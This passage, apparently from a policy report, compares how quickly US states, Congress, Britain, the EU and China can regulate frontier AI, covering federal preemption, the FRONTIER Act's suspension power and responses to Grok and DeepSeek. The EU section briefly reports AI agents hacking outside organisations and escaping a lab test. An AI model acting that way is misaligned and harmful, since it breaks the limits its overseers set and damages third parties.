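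Secrecy is harder for states to get round. The federal testing scheme of June 2026 relies on classified tests by the National Security Agency, and states have no right to see the results. A governor with power to shut down a model might have to decide based on the developer's own account of the danger. That account would be weak evidence, for the same reasons that applied to sceptical senators in April.

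Companies also worry about conflicting duties. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws, though the conflict is mild so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, citing the California, New York and Illinois measures as examples. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours would meet both New York's deadline and California's ordinary one. The laws are compatible because New York and Illinois had months to copy California's approach. Legislatures writing emergency rules within days of the same event would have no such model, so the earliest rules would also be the most likely to conflict.

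## What would federal preemption do to response time?

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme when the two conflict. Some versions of preemption would leave states as free to respond to a warning event as they are now. Others would leave Congress, which has the most veto points, as the only legislature that could respond. Under several proposals from 2025 and 2026, Illinois could not have passed its July law.

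Congress preempts state law expressly when it says in a statute which state laws it overrides. In 1978, for example, it barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. Preemption is implied when a statute doesn't mention state law but a court finds that the two can't coexist because nobody could obey both, the state law obstructs what Congress intended, or federal rules already fill the field. An express clause can override state laws on the day it takes effect. Implied preemption usually requires a lawsuit, and companies normally have to obey the state law until a judge blocks it.

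An express preemption clause can set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. If that rule is a floor, a state could still require a report within 24 hours, but if it is a ceiling, the state could not, even if an incident the week before had shown that 72 hours was too long.

### Which routes stay open

A federal floor adds a federal duty and displaces only weaker state laws, so any state could still pass stricter rules after a warning event. At worst, it might slow a few states whose legislators think the federal government is already handling the matter.

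A federal ceiling prevents states from passing stricter rules on any subject it covers. In the earlier example, at least one of ten states had a 65 per cent chance of passing a safety law within three months of an event. If Congress has a 5 per cent chance of passing one in the same period, the chance that Congress or at least one state does so is about 67 per cent without preemption and 5 per cent under a ceiling.

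A federal ceiling compares better with state action if Congress also gives an official the power to act, for instance by halting a dangerous model. To match the ten states, the official would have to use that power after about 65 per cent of events. If the states' combined chance of acting were only 30 per cent, because they copied one another or were out of session, an official who acted after a third of events would respond more often than they would. The official could also act sooner, since an order can bind a developer on the day it arrives, whereas Illinois's duties come into force 269 days after the Mythos Preview announcement.

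Response would be slowest under a freeze on state laws with no federal rule to replace them. New rules would have to come through Congress, and passing them there would be harder because developers who face no state laws have little reason to want a federal one. A time limit would help little, since a three-year freeze that began in early 2024 would have covered every warning event of 2026.

### Attempts to remove state laws without replacing them

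House Republicans proposed a freeze of this kind in 2025. Their budget bill, which passed the House 215 to 214 on 22 May, included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the ban covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce but exempted laws that impose criminal penalties.

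Budget bills of this type need only a simple majority in the Senate, so supporters of the ban did not have to overcome a filibuster. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the Senate still removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, after opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz and other senators who had supported the ban voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

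The ban might also have failed in court. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study of past technologies, cites a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private companies or people. Defenders of the ban could have answered that the Court has enforced the 1978 airline law, which cut federal regulation while barring state rules.

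In November 2025 Republican lawmakers circulated new language to stop states enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but their leaders dropped the idea in early December and Congress passed the bill without it. The measure had enough opponents in both parties to put the defence bill at risk.

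President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order did not displace any state law, because a president needs a statute to do that. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objected on the same grounds four days after the signing.

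The White House asked Congress for such a statute on 20 March 2026, when it published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the White House wanted Congress to preempt state laws on developers' liability and avoid creating a new regulator, but that a lack of consensus could doom the plan. For response time, the framework was nearly as bad as the 2025 ban, because it would have limited what states could do and given no federal official a new power to act quickly.

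### What the litigation has achieved

By late November 2026, almost a year after the order, the Justice Department had not won a ruling that federal law displaces a state AI law. It had taken part in at least two cases, neither about a frontier safety law.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing and similar matters. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over it. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May, 154 days after Trump's order. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but they were probably not the main cause. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and in August 2025, months before the order, he called a special session to consider changing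 it.

The other case concerned a Minnesota law against AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company in August, as Raw Story reported in *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue. The company has appealed, but its argument is based on free speech, so a victory would not establish that federal law displaces state AI rules.

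The Federal Trade Commission has instead offered a theory of implied preemption. On 1 July it voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, so states could ignore it until a court agreed.

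The order's threats do not seem to have deterred Illinois, where the House unanimously passed the state's frontier law more than five months after Trump signed the order. Some legislators elsewhere may have held back bills to protect their states' broadband money, but there is no record of how many.

### The clauses of 2026

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft that combines a limit on state laws with some federal duties. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), as published by Trahan's office, would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would keep their general laws and could still regulate what happens once a model is on the market. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

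The draft's timing was poor for safety. Its ban on state rules on AI development would have taken effect without delay, while large developers would have had up to a year to hire a licensed auditor. Both the ban and the audit requirement would have ended after three years, so Congress would in effect have replaced three years of state rules with about two years of federal audits. The audits could have revealed a danger quickly, because an auditor who learned that a safety finding no longer held would have had seven days to report it. But it was unclear what would happen if a developer's precautions proved inadequate.

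Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft's federal provisions the best yet proposed but thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expected courts to ask whether a state law has the effect of regulating development, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, when it treated a California ban on selling certain pork as a command to slaughterhouses. Read that way, the preemption clause would block a Texas law against building systems to produce child abuse imagery, and perhaps state rules on children's chatbots. A state responding to a warning event would not know whether its law would survive, and a developer could use that doubt to sue.

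The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced on 23 July, is narrower. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws survive. State attorneys general could opt in to receive safety reports and enforce the federal duties.

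The bill also has something the June draft lacked, a federal power to stop a model. According to the bill text that Lori Trahan's office published, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), it would work as follows:

- The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", broadly a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
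- A provisional order binds the developer as soon as it is served, without a warning if the danger is too urgent for one.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
- Courts cannot suspend a provisional order except on constitutional grounds. It lapses after 45 days at most.
- A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after a fresh finding.

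An order would be binding, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. One provisional order would have lasted long enough to cover the June 2026 controls on Anthropic, which ran for 18 days. Unlike the export letter, an order could cover American users as well as foreigners. The section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer stretch an export law for that purpose, which matters most if the danger is real but the secretary will not act.

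The bill's standing duties would start much later than its emergency power. Officials would have 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire one. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027 and officials granted a licence on the day the rules were due, developers might not have to hire an auditor until late August 2028. Illinois's audits are due to start in January 2028. If the bill preempted state audit requirements from enactment, developers could therefore go without compulsory audits for about eight months longer.

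The three subjects in Section 9 do not include shutting a model down. The shutdown power that California's advisers recommended in November might therefore survive the bill, although a developer could argue that it is implicitly preempted because it conflicts with the federal order system. Under the June draft, a state probably could still have ordered a company to withdraw a released model, but could not have capped how much work AI systems do on their successors, because that work is part of development.

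The Senate negotiators' draft also combined a ceiling with a federal power to block models. They never published a text, so nobody outside the talks can say which state laws it would have displaced. By November, Trahan wanted a floor, and the outline Trahan published on the 19th would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Courts would probably have to decide what "more protective" means. A state rule that required faster reports but covered fewer companies could be in dispute for months.

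| Arrangement | Who could adopt a new binding rule after a warning event | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| No preemption | Congress, any state, agencies with existing powers | The law in December 2026 |
| Freeze with no federal rule | Congress, agencies with existing powers | House budget bill, 2025 |
| Ceiling with federal duties | Congress, agencies with existing or new powers, states on subjects outside the ceiling | June draft, 2026 |
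| Ceiling with a power to act | The commerce secretary within a day, Congress, states on subjects outside the ceiling | FRONTIER Act |
| Floor | Congress, any state whose rule is stricter, agencies with existing or new powers | Trahan's November outline |

### The case for one national standard

Developers spend enormous sums to build a model once, then sell it in every state. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that markets like this suit national rules, because a state's regulators can't take account of the burdens they impose on everyone else. A single strict state could decide which models people in the other 49 may use, although those people never voted for its legislators. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the act, praising its uniform standards as an alternative to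 a "fifty-state patchwork".

The stronger argument is that the federal government has more regulatory expertise. Bullock expects Illinois's audits to get worse because developers choose and pay their auditors, who will compete to be the least troublesome. Illinois has no agency able to write and enforce detailed rules against this, whereas the Commerce Department has decades of experience with complex regulation. Bullock also points out that a government can't build this capacity in days or even months. If responding to a future danger will take an expert regulator, Congress has to create one beforehand and give it duties to enforce, because it will learn its job only by enforcing them.

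The case for a national system is also partly about speed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant and has a permanent incident response programme. A similar agency for AI could find out within hours whether a developer's account of a capability jump was accurate, and it could use classified tests that no state can see. Fifty state legislatures that started work after the jump would have neither advantage, and their hurried rules might conflict.

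### The case for state authority

By December 2026, the states had enacted every standing safety duty that applies to frontier developers as a group, and Congress had enacted none. The FRONTIER Act and the June draft both depend on the states' work. Bullock found that the June draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53. CSIS likewise says that the states' more modest experiments became law and could serve as a blueprint for Congress.

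A ceiling would also tie the rules to what was known in one year. Bullock's main worry about the June draft was that it would stop states from passing laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, after new models had shown dangers that seemed far-fetched in 2026. Congress could update its rules, but an update would need the agreement of the same veto players as the original. If the head of an agency chooses not to use its powers, a ceiling leaves nobody else to respond. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, according to Bullock, although his department sent the June letter.

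State rules that are too strict are easier to correct than national rules that are too weak. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect in 2016, and President Obama signed a federal law overriding it less than a month later. Companies that dislike a state's rule have the money and the motive to press Congress for relief, while the public has no comparable lobby when a national rule turns out to be too weak.

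The arguments for federal preemption and for state legislation are both sound, but for response time the case for the states is stronger until a federal regulator exists. The expertise argument supports creating that regulator, which Congress could do without first stopping states from legislating, by setting minimum standards that states may exceed. Uniformity is a better reason to bar states from exceeding federal standards, but it is a weak one at present because the duties in California, New York and Illinois are so similar.

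### How Congress preempted states before

Congress has rarely displaced state laws without a federal replacement. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that it tends to act when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than a single federal rule, and when supporters of regulation are willing to bargain.

Food labelling followed this pattern. In the late 1980s many states considered labelling bills, and manufacturers began to lobby for preemption. President George H. W. Bush's administration at first doubted that preemption was needed, and state leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress then wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change, and the administration came to support a uniform standard. The FRONTIER Act would give state attorneys general a similar enforcement role.

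California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case, and called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and others considered their own rules. Congress authorised federal limits in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, but let California seek a waiver to keep stricter rules. By contrast, Congress replaced Vermont's labelling rule with a far weaker federal one, at a time when no other state had a labelling rule in force and about half were considering one.

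In all three cases, federal action followed pressure from the states. A ban on state AI laws would therefore have removed the pressure that usually produces a national rule. Federal control can also be strict. Critics have accused both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of delaying useful products, so a developer that wants preemption to escape regulation may regret getting it.

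### A bargain that loses votes

State laws can make a sceptic more willing to accept federal duties. Suppose a sceptic's ideal point is 30 on the earlier scale, and state laws have raised the standard developers face in practice to 45. The sceptic would accept a federal ceiling of up to 45 in place of the state laws. If there were no state laws and the rule was at 25, the sceptic would accept nothing above 35.

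But the advocate prefers the state laws to any ceiling below 45, so a ceiling at 45 is the only one that both would accept. To make a deal, the two sides need something else to trade. Developers gain from having one set of rules instead of several, and advocates gain federal testing and a federal power to halt models, which most states can't offer.

Trading preemption for federal safety rules has produced bills. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 ban, tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock. Trahan agreed after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and Obernolte accepted audits and reporting duties in return. The *FRONTIER Act* has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan (2026). In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) explains that OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June proposed a "reverse federalism"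 that would turn state laws into federal ones. A company has more reason to propose this when it already has to obey those state laws.

The same clause gave opponents a reason to reject the whole package. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the June draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Industry, labour and civil society groups also objected to it, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, preferred the July bill but still called its preemption clause controversial. The group's own proposals include narrow, conditional preemption, so it does not oppose the idea on principle. Leaving preemption out also loses votes. Cruz objected to Mark Warner's bill in September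 partly because, he said, federal standards had to address state laws.

In 2025 and 2026, preemption helped members of Congress write bipartisan bills but made those bills harder to pass. The evidence that it made them harder to pass is less direct, because the Senate's 99 to 1 vote was on a ban that offered nothing in return, and no preemption clause with federal duties attached has reached a vote in either chamber. President Trump's reluctance and the election might have stopped the FRONTIER Act even without Section 9.

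Trahan's floor would probably win back Democrats who objected to the ceiling. It would also take away most of what Obernolte, the developers and the White House wanted from the bargain, and Trump can veto the result. A middle course, modelled on the car emissions compromise, would be for Congress to set a ceiling but let California go further. Carmakers found two standards workable. California could then still start a rule quickly, but only if its waiver did not need federal approval each time. The emissions law requires that approval, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled three of California's waivers.

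## Do the UK, the EU and China respond faster?

Britain and China need far fewer people to agree on a binding rule than the United States does, yet neither has reliably been faster. China's rules for chatbots took effect 258 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Britain can pass a law in a day, but it has been promising one on advanced AI since July 2024. In January 2026, when users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began making sexualised images of real people, Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access before Britain, the EU or the United States had made any decision.

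### Britain can act in a day and often doesn't

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons is the only veto player for most laws. The House of Lords can delay an ordinary bill by about a year but cannot stop it, and judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The fastest ordinary route is a fast-track bill, such as the steel act that Parliament passed on a single Saturday in 2025.

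Ministers can go faster still under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations without a bill. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, and breaking them can be a crime. The conditions are strict:

- An emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen, and it must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security. Disruption to energy supplies, money or communications counts.
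- The need must be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow.
- The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

As under California's emergency law, an AI attack in progress would be a much stronger basis for emergency action than a worrying test score. The imminent release of a model's weights might also qualify if officials had strong evidence that attackers would use the model immediately.

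The Act may also be harder to use against a threat the government already knew about. In March 2020, ministers chose to write a new statute for the pandemic partly because the government had known about the virus for weeks, so a court might have decided that it had had time to legislate. A developer's lawyers could make the same argument about dangerous AI systems, which people have predicted for years. Parliament can also legislate so quickly that ministers would find it harder to claim they could not wait for it.

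Britain has hardly used this speed on AI. In July 2024 the new Labour government, with a majority of more than 150 seats, promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. Ministers expected to publish a bill within months. They put it off early in 2025, when the Trump administration was turning against AI regulation, and in June 2025 they postponed it by at least another year in favour of a broader bill. By early December 2026 they had not introduced a bill. Britain's AI Security Institute tests many of the leading models, but developers take part voluntarily.

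Nobody vetoed the bill. The government was worried about growth and relations with Washington, and it preferred its existing rules. The Lords did make legislating somewhat harder. In 2025 they repeatedly sent back a data bill because they wanted AI companies to disclose their use of copyrighted work, and ministers had reason to expect the same dispute over an AI bill.

### The European Union needs three agreements for a new law

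The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, must both approve them. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 15 countries that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

The EU's AI Act took more than three years, from its proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force on 1 August 2024. In March 2020, the same institutions took only 17 days to release EU funds for the pandemic, but that measure, like the American bank rescue, gave out money and imposed no duties on companies.

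The treaties also have an emergency route that bypasses Parliament. Under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council can adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission. On 14 September 2022, during the energy crisis, the Commission proposed a cap on the revenues of many electricity producers. The Council adopted it 22 days later, and it bound companies across the EU.

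Article 122 covers economic difficulties, especially shortages of products such as energy, so the Council would have trouble using it for a rule on testing AI models. It would have a better case if AI-run attacks were already interrupting power or payments. Parliament would probably object, as it did in 2025 when it sued the Council for using the article to set up a €150 billion defence loan scheme.

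### Powers the AI Act has already handed over

The Commission can do several things about frontier models without a new law. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning broadly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. Developers must test and secure these models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

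**Changing the threshold.** The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that it writes itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates the procedure. The act enters into force unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months, and it ends early if both confirm that they will not object.

A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council blocks it, whereas inaction in the US Senate leaves the existing rule in place. Blocking the act takes a majority of all 720 members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so a minority can delay it but not stop it. The act would still take about three months, and it could only change which models the existing duties cover, not add a new duty.

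Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, the Commission can classify a single model as posing systemic risk without asking Parliament or the Council. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The EU rules governing the panel require at least a simple majority for an alert, and the Commission's text of *Article 90* requires the alert to set out the facts and reasons.

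The largest models are above the threshold anyway, so designation matters mainly when a smaller model turns out to be unexpectedly dangerous, which is one form a capability jump could take. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. This can happen before training ends, so officials may hear of a model well before the public does.

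The strongest power is in Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, under which the Commission may "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article sets no waiting period, though officials may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any resulting promises binding. This power is similar in speed to the American export letter of June 2026, but the law behind it was written for AI models, so a court would have less reason to doubt that it applies.

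The Commission could not impose fines under these powers until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The first test came almost immediately, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked the companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed.

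There was also legal doubt, raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that the exemption still applied to an agent that got out of a laboratory and attacked somebody.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information the foundation of the system, so it is reasonable for the Commission to start with questions. But about four months after the Hugging Face incident, the Commission had not publicly restricted a model or fined anybody. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that urged the Commission to use every step up to removal from the market. The letter also warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own reports,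 which the EU needs the means to check. No other institution had to approve a restriction, so the delay reflects the Commission's own caution, a small staff and the uncertain scope of the law.

### China writes narrow rules quickly

In China, only the Communist Party leadership can reliably block a policy. The national legislature passes the main laws, but ministries and agencies can issue binding rules under them without a vote. The most important agency for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet.

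OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days later. It issued the final Interim Measures with six other government bodies on 13 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August, 258 days after the release. Companies offering chatbots to the public became responsible for what the chatbots produced, and companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

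Other governments took longer to respond to the same technology:

- In the United States, the duty to report on large models took effect after 425 days, and only because President Biden used a 1950 law.
- The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied after 976 days, and the Commission could fine developers for breaking them after 1,341.
- Britain has no equivalent.

If speed followed the number of veto players, Britain would have come close behind China.

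China also had a head start. It had regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. Officials had finished rules on synthetic text, images and video just before ChatGPT appeared, and those took effect on 10 January 2023. The drafters could copy much of the new rules from these earlier ones. Chinese companies also had a reason to want the new rules, because most were waiting for official permission to open their chatbots to the public. The search company Baidu opened its chatbot to the public on 31 August, 16 days after the new rules took effect.

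The Cyberspace Administration also did not get everything it first proposed. The April draft required a chatbot's output to be true and accurate. The final text called only for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted research and services not offered to the public in China. Companies and academics had criticised the draft, and some of the ministries that signed the final version were responsible for industry and growth. None of them had a formal veto, but their objections weakened the text, much as advisers without a vote weakened Trump's executive order in June 2026.

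China is no faster than other governments at writing a comprehensive AI law. The government put one on its legislative plans in 2023 and 2024, then left it off the 2025 plan. The Interim Measures mostly concern what chatbots may tell the public, and they do not require models to be tested for hacking ability.

Chinese regulators hardly need a rule to act against a single company, though. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. The Cyberspace Administration opened a security review on 2 July and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app on 4 July. Officials could probably withdraw a dangerous Chinese model just as fast. The drawback is that the government can reverse its policies just as suddenly. Investors in Chinese technology saw this in the following years, when the government relaxed much of its campaign against the industry as abruptly as it had begun.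 MacIntyre had found the same problem in Suharto's Indonesia.

### One scandal, many governments

It is hard to compare how quickly countries regulate AI because they are rarely responding to the same thing. The Grok scandal allows a fairer comparison. In late 2025, users of the social network X found that its built-in AI, Grok, would edit photographs of real people, including children, to remove their clothes (Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*). The scandal has no exact start date, so the table counts from 1 January 2026.

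| Place | First official step | Days | First binding measure against the service or its developer | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Notice to X and xAI, 3 January | 2 | Block, 11 January | 10 |
| Indonesia | Block, 10 January | 9 | The same block | 9 |
| UK | Regulator demands an explanation, 5 January | 4 | No decision on X by 14 October | – |
| EU | Order to X to keep documents, 8 January | 7 | Ban on nudification systems, adopted 8 July, applied 2 December | 188 and 335 |
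| US Congress | Senate passes a bill, 13 January | 12 | None; the bill was about people who make the images | – |
| California | Attorney general opens an investigation, 14 January | 13 | None; a demand to stop on 16 January relied on existing law | – |
| Minnesota | Legislature passes a ban in the spring | – | Ban in force, 1 August | 212 |

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok (Nangoy, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*, 2026). Malaysia's communications regulator followed the next day. It had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, and it called the block a precaution while the legal process continued (The Vibes, *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok*, 2026). Both governments lifted their blocks after X promised safeguards, Malaysia on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February.

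In 1997 MacIntyre counted one veto player in each of these countries. By 2026 both had governments of many parties, which by that count should have slowed them down. They did not slow down, because officials already had the legal power to block online services that carried obscene material, and had used it many times before. The decision never went to a parliament or a coalition meeting.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, was also quick at first. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to reply (RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*) and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom explains that under the Online Safety Act 2023 it must then gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before it makes a final one. It normally needs a court order to have a service blocked.

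The law also had a gap. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported in February that the investigation covered the spread of images on X but not xAI, which makes Grok, because the Act gives Ofcom limited power over standalone chatbots. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content, complaints and reporting, and the case was still open. These steps protect a company from a hasty decision, and Indonesia's ministry took none of them before its block.

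The British government had one law nearly ready. In June 2025 Parliament had made it a crime to create sexual images of adults without their consent, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force. On 12 January the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that they would do so, and the offence took effect in early February. This made Britain one of the first countries to change the law in force after the scandal, but the offence applies to the people who make the images.

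On 13 January the US Senate passed by unanimous consent a narrow bill letting victims sue people who create such images. The House had not passed it, so it had no immediate effect. A 2025 federal law, the Take It Down Act, already gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a complaint. Minnesota went further by banning nudification tools, in the law that xAI failed to have suspended.

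It is hard to tell which of these measures changed Grok. xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers on 8 January, before any country had blocked Grok, according to BOL News' *Grok AI temporary restricted in Malaysia over explicit content*. About a week later, X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in pictures. By then two countries had blocked Grok, there were British and Californian investigations, and there had been a great deal of bad publicity. Any of these could have prompted the change.

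### How the ban reached European law

The Commission opened a case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law lets the Commission order temporary measures in urgent cases before it finishes an investigation. The Commission warned that it might do this but held off after X changed Grok. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* points out that the law covers only platforms and search engines, so it could apply to Grok inside X but not to a separate nudification app.

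To ban the apps themselves, the EU had to amend the AI Act, which normally takes years. But the Commission had already proposed an amendment on 19 November 2025, before the scandal. This was the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through the European Parliament, told Euronews that legislators saw the bill as an opportunity to fill a gap in the law. In March Parliament backed a version with the ban by 569 votes to 45 (heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*). Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on 7 May, and the law entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal.

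The bill moved quickly because it had a deadline. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. If the three institutions had failed to agree, the duties would have begun on schedule. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The deadline made the Omnibus Europe's version of a must-pass bill, and nobody wanted to be seen opposing the ban, which was a popular addition to it.

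So the EU's fastest AI legislation of the year was mainly a postponement. The new dates took effect three days after the law's publication, on grounds of urgency stated in the text, while the ban on AI nudifiers did not apply until 2 December. The ban covers systems intended to make such images and systems that foreseeably make them because they lack reasonable safeguards, but it does not stop companies from developing models able to make them. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, but also found that officials had yet to settle how national authorities and the Commission would divide enforcement.

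The Omnibus left the duties on frontier models in place, but it shows what kind of AI law the three veto players could agree on quickly. Companies and many governments wanted the delay, Parliament wanted the ban, and each side could accept the other's part. A proposal for strict new tests on frontier developers would have had no such trade and no deadline by which everyone needed a deal.

### DeepSeek, a year earlier

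The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It performed nearly as well as the best American models and was free to use, which surprised many officials. Their immediate worry was that the company stored users' data in China.

On 30 January, 10 days after the release, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data because it found the company's answers about its data practices inadequate. It had given OpenAI the same order over ChatGPT in March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, and lifted it four weeks later when OpenAI made changes. Texas barred DeepSeek from state government devices on 31 January, and Australia barred it from federal government devices on 4 February. In mid-February South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads until it had improved its practices, which took until late April.

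South Korea's parliament had impeached the president two months earlier. An acting president was running the country, and the opposition controlled parliament. Agreeing on a new AI law that month would have been very hard, but the privacy regulator could act under its existing powers.

Two members of the US House introduced a bill in early February to ban DeepSeek from federal devices. Congress eventually dealt with part of the problem in the annual defence act, which ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The president signed the act on 18 December, 332 days after the release. The British government issued no general ban and treated the app as a matter of personal choice.

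These measures mostly addressed privacy and espionage, and few concerned R1's capabilities. They also applied only to the app or to government users. Anyone, including people in Italy and South Korea, could still download the model's weights and run them.

### What the order follows

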